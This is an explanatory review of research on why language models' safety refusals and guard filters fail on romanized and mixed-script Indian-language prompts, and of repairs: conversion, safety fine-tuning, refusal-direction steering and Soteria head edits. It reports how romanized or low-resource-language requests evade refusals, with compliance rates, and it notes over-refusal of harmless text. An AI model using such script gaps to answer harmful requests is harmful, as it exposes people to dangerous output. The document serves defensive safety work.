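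Safety training is more likely to carry over to romanized text if the model represents a romanized sentence much as it represents the English or native-script version. *RomanSetu* (Husain, Dabre and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2's representations of matched sentences, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. English scored 0.50 with romanized Hindi and 0.40 with Hindi in Devanagari, while the two Hindi versions scored only 0.34 with each other. In Tamil, the two scripts were about equally close to English.

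These scores are correlations, and they come from the model's last layer, which is used to predict the next token. Text in Latin letters may therefore look closer to English partly because similar letters follow. In the Bengali tests, four of six models complied with more harmful requests when the text was romanized than when it was in native script, so closeness to English does not seem to be enough to make models refuse more reliably.

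*RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence on whether a model stores the same meaning for a word in native script and in Latin letters. In one experiment, a model translated a word such as "sun" into Italian. Partway through, the researchers replaced its internal activity for that word with activity from another prompt containing, say, the Hindi word for "elephant". If the replacement carried the meaning, the model should then produce the Italian for "elephant". Replacements from native-script and romanized words had almost the same effect on Gemma 2's output, so the model had evidently stored nearly the same concept for both.

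The study used single common words, and software chose their spelling. It shows that a model can reach the same meaning from either script, but it doesn't show whether a model does so for a whole message full of unusual spellings, or whether it would then refuse.

Saji and colleagues also looked at which words Gemma's intermediate layers favoured as it wrote in Indian scripts. Romanized fragments sometimes appeared before the native-script word. The researchers didn't change anything inside the model in this analysis, so the finding doesn't show that the romanized step is necessary.

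### One refusal signal or several

Safety training centred on English might teach a model to refuse only in English, or it might create a general refusal mechanism that other languages trigger less reliably. Wang and colleagues tested these two explanations with a "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. If languages share one refusal mechanism, adding the direction computed from English requests should make the model refuse in other languages.

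In Gemma-2-9B, adding the English direction reduced compliance with harmful requests to 0% in most of the 14 languages tested. In Yoruba, a West African language with much less training data, compliance fell only from 58% to 28%. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well as the English one. The experiment is causal because the researchers changed the model's internal activity and measured the effect.

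*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-14B with three more languages. The English direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little or no reliable effect on refusals in any language. The shared mechanism therefore seems to work only partly for some languages.

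Ivanova's compliance figures include every reply that isn't a refusal, so they may include confused ones. In Belarusian, 24% of replies were not refusals, but only 16% counted as successful attacks. The gap could be larger in Tajik or Bashkir, which the model probably reads less well.

Wang and colleagues suggest that refusals fail in languages other than English because the model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly. The evidence for this is mostly correlational and not very consistent. On their separation measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. But it complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German and with 83% in Yoruba, despite the higher separation score in Yoruba. The idea gets more support from an experiment in which the researchers took requests the model had answered and shifted its internal activity towards the activity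 seen for requests it had refused. The model then refused nearly all the requests it had previously answered.

Neither study tested an Indian language or romanized text. Romanized Hindi may behave like Belarusian, with a working refusal mechanism that the prompt triggers too weakly, or romanized Telugu may behave more like Tajik. A researcher with an open model could test this by adding the English refusal direction to matched prompts in both scripts. The test should include harmless requests, since adding the direction to every prompt may make the model refuse those too.

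### Converting the text first

The simplest repair is to convert romanized text to native script, or translate it into English, before it reaches the chatbot or the filter. The Bengali tests contain the same prompts in both scripts, so they show what effect perfect conversion to Bengali script would have. It would nearly halve the share of unsafe prompts that the guard model PolyGuard misses, and lower GPT-4.1 mini's compliance with harmful requests by 9 points. But it would raise Command A+'s compliance by 14 points, probably because the model could then understand the requests.

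For that reason, it may be better to convert text only for the filter and give the chatbot the original. The filter could also check both versions and block a message if it flags either. With PolyGuard's error rates and perfect conversion, this would miss at most 33% of unsafe Bengali prompts and have a false-alarm rate between 5.6% and 7.9%.

Real converters make mistakes, for example when two words share a romanized spelling. Under the spelling rules that Pant and colleagues used, the Nepali words पनि ("also") and पानी ("water") both become "pani". In a sample of Nepali text, 3.8% of the distinct romanized words were ambiguous in this way, but they made up 13.8% of all word occurrences because many of them are common. A converter has to use context to choose the right word, which is hard in a three-word message.

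Gharami and colleagues describe several earlier converters. One, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 0.89 out of 1 on letter overlap with the correct Hindi text but only 0.63 on word overlap, so a few wrong letters can make many words wrong. Its test text was also more regular than real messages. Another project reduced word errors by 3.3 percentage points by using the whole sentence as context.

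*RomanSetu* shows a similar loss from converting a model's romanized output back into native script. Husain and colleagues trained one version of Llama 2 on romanized text and another on native script, then compared their translations from English into Hindi. The romanized version led by 10.3 points when both sets of translations were in Latin letters, but by only 5.0 when both were in Devanagari. Converting its output therefore seems to have removed about half of its advantage.

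Translation into English can also change a message's meaning or lose its politeness, irony and euphemism, so a system should keep the original beside the translation. Dan and colleagues warn that translation can introduce or hide toxicity, and that errors and shifts in meaning pass from the translation to the filter, especially in mixed-language text. In the maternal health study, converting every message to native script made GPT-4o miss more emergencies, while rechecking only uncertain messages made it miss fewer.

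Conversion also takes time. Gharami and colleagues' converter has only 60 million parameters, so it should add much less delay than a large model would. Conversion can increase or reduce the chatbot's own computation, depending on its tokenizer. Converting Hindi from Latin letters to Devanagari would make the text about 2.5 times as long in tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer (1 / 0.40), but about 43% shorter with Sarvam-1's (1 − 1 / 1.76).

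A simpler variant is to tell the chatbot to translate the question before answering. Yoo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs*, tested this with Qwen3 on exam questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. Average accuracy rose from 68.6% to 74.5%, and to 76.8% when the prompt included five worked examples that moved from the original language to English in stages. In Swahili and Telugu, which did not appear in the examples, the staged method raised accuracy from 39.4% to 46.0%.

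The method needs no training, but the model has to restate the question before answering, which makes replies slower and more expensive. The study measured accuracy in standard scripts rather than safety. Restating a harmful request in English might trigger the model's English refusals or help it give a better harmful answer, so testers have to measure refusals separately.

### Adding mixed and romanized examples to safety training

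If a model understands a request and recognises the harm but answers anyway, conversion may not help. The more direct repair is to train it on refusals in the forms people type.

The evidence for this is encouraging but indirect. Training on all three written forms made a Bengali guard model much better at labelling romanized prompts. But a guard model only has to label prompts, while a chat model has to refuse harmful requests and still answer everything else well. The Nepali experiment, which Pant and colleagues ran on a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, shows that a few thousand examples can noticeably change a small model's romanized output.

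A balanced training set would pair harmful requests with suitable refusals, and similar harmless requests with useful answers. Without the harmless half, the model could learn to refuse requests just because they are in Latin-letter Hindi. If the developer wrote 500 requests of each kind, each in eight forms (English, Devanagari, three romanized spellings and three spellings of a mixed version), the set would have 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 examples, close to the 9,000 in the Nepali study. The computing would be cheap, and most of the cost would be paying bilingual writers and reviewers.

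Pant and colleagues' software gave each word only one spelling, so their results don't show whether the models would work on other spellings. A developer who uses a single conversion program could get excellent test scores but little improvement on real messages. All versions of a request should go in either the training data or the test data, not both, and the test data should include spellings that people typed.

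Any further training can weaken refusals that already worked, so the developer has to retest English and every other supported language. The training set should also include examples of safe help and of careful replies to people in distress.

### Changing part of the model

*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) edits the model directly instead of training it on new refusals. It uses five harmless tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, translated into each language, to find the attention heads that matter for that language. Attention heads are small components that pass information between words.

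For each task, the researchers give the model examples with the answers shuffled, which makes it less likely to answer correctly. They then replace the activity of one head with its average activity on correctly matched examples:

effect of the head = probability of the correct answer with the replacement − probability without it

For example, if the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.20 to 0.35, the head's effect is 0.15. Averaging this effect over many examples and tasks shows which heads are most important for each language.

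Next, the researchers train a copy of the model to give harmful answers, then compare its parameters with the original's to find the changes that made it more harmful. They keep only the changes in the chosen heads and subtract a multiple of these from the original model. The edit affects about 3% of the parameters.

A second version makes one edit for all languages, using heads that rank highly in at least 75% of them. The table shows its effect on the percentage of harmful responses to MultiJail, the multilingual set of harmful requests.

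| Model | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54 → 22 | 34 → 32 | 52 → 22 | 30 → 16 |
| Qwen2 7B | 37 → 20 | 14 → 11 | 47 → 34 | 30 → 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 27 → 18 | 20 → 2 | 10 → 4 | 5 → 2 |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 35 → 20 | 16 → 15 | 26 → 22 | 23 → 21 |

All the rates fell, but some changes are small enough to be due to chance. The gains were weaker on the researchers' own set of 250 prompts per language, where Llama's rate in Hindi stayed at 17%, and Phi's rose from 12% to 18% in Telugu and from 14% to 17% in Bengali. According to the paper's text, rates in low-resource languages often exceeded 60% before the edit, but the highest rate in its table is 52%.

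The causal test used to choose heads shows that a head helps with harmless tasks in a language, not that it causes harmful answers. The fall in harmful responses shows that the edit as a whole works, but not why. The edit may make the model worse at the language, so that more of its replies are confused. Scores on two general knowledge tests hardly changed, but if those tests were in English, they wouldn't reveal a loss of ability in Hindi.

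The main results also don't cover prompts in romanized or mixed text, or how often the model refuses harmless requests. A developer who wants to use *Soteria* for Hinglish would need to find the important heads with Hinglish tasks, because they may differ from the ones for Devanagari. The edit doesn't slow the model down, but it requires access to the parameters, so a company that uses a closed model through an online service can't make it.

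### Matching the repair to the fault

The retests should use new requests in spellings that the repair has not seen, with native speakers checking a sample of the labels.

| Diagnosis | Repair to try first | Retest that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The model mistranslates the prompt | Train it on more romanized text, or convert the text first | Translations improve, and harmful responses don't rise |
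| It translates correctly but misses the harm | Add harmful and harmless examples in that form to safety training | It tells new harmful requests from matched harmless ones |
| It recognises the harm but answers | Add refusals in that form, or test *Soteria* on an open model | Harmful responses fall, with no loss in English or on harmless requests |
| Only the filter misses it | Train the filter on that form, or also give it a converted copy | Misses fall, and false alarms stay acceptable, on text that people typed |
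| The model refuses harmless text | Add useful answers to harmless requests in that form | It answers phrases such as "Is process ko kaise kill karun?" and still refuses harmful requests |
| It understands a health message but misjudges its urgency | Write clearer rules and recheck uncertain messages | It catches more emergencies in each script |

A good diagnosis also predicts which requests a repair will fix. In the invented example, the model recognised the harm in 24 of the 40 requests it answered. A tester could give the model refusal training that leaves out those 40 requests, then send them again. If the training fixes most of the 24 but few of the 6 that the model mistranslated, the diagnosis was probably right. If it fixes the same share of both groups, it may have just made the model refuse more often, and the matched harmless requests should show whether it did.
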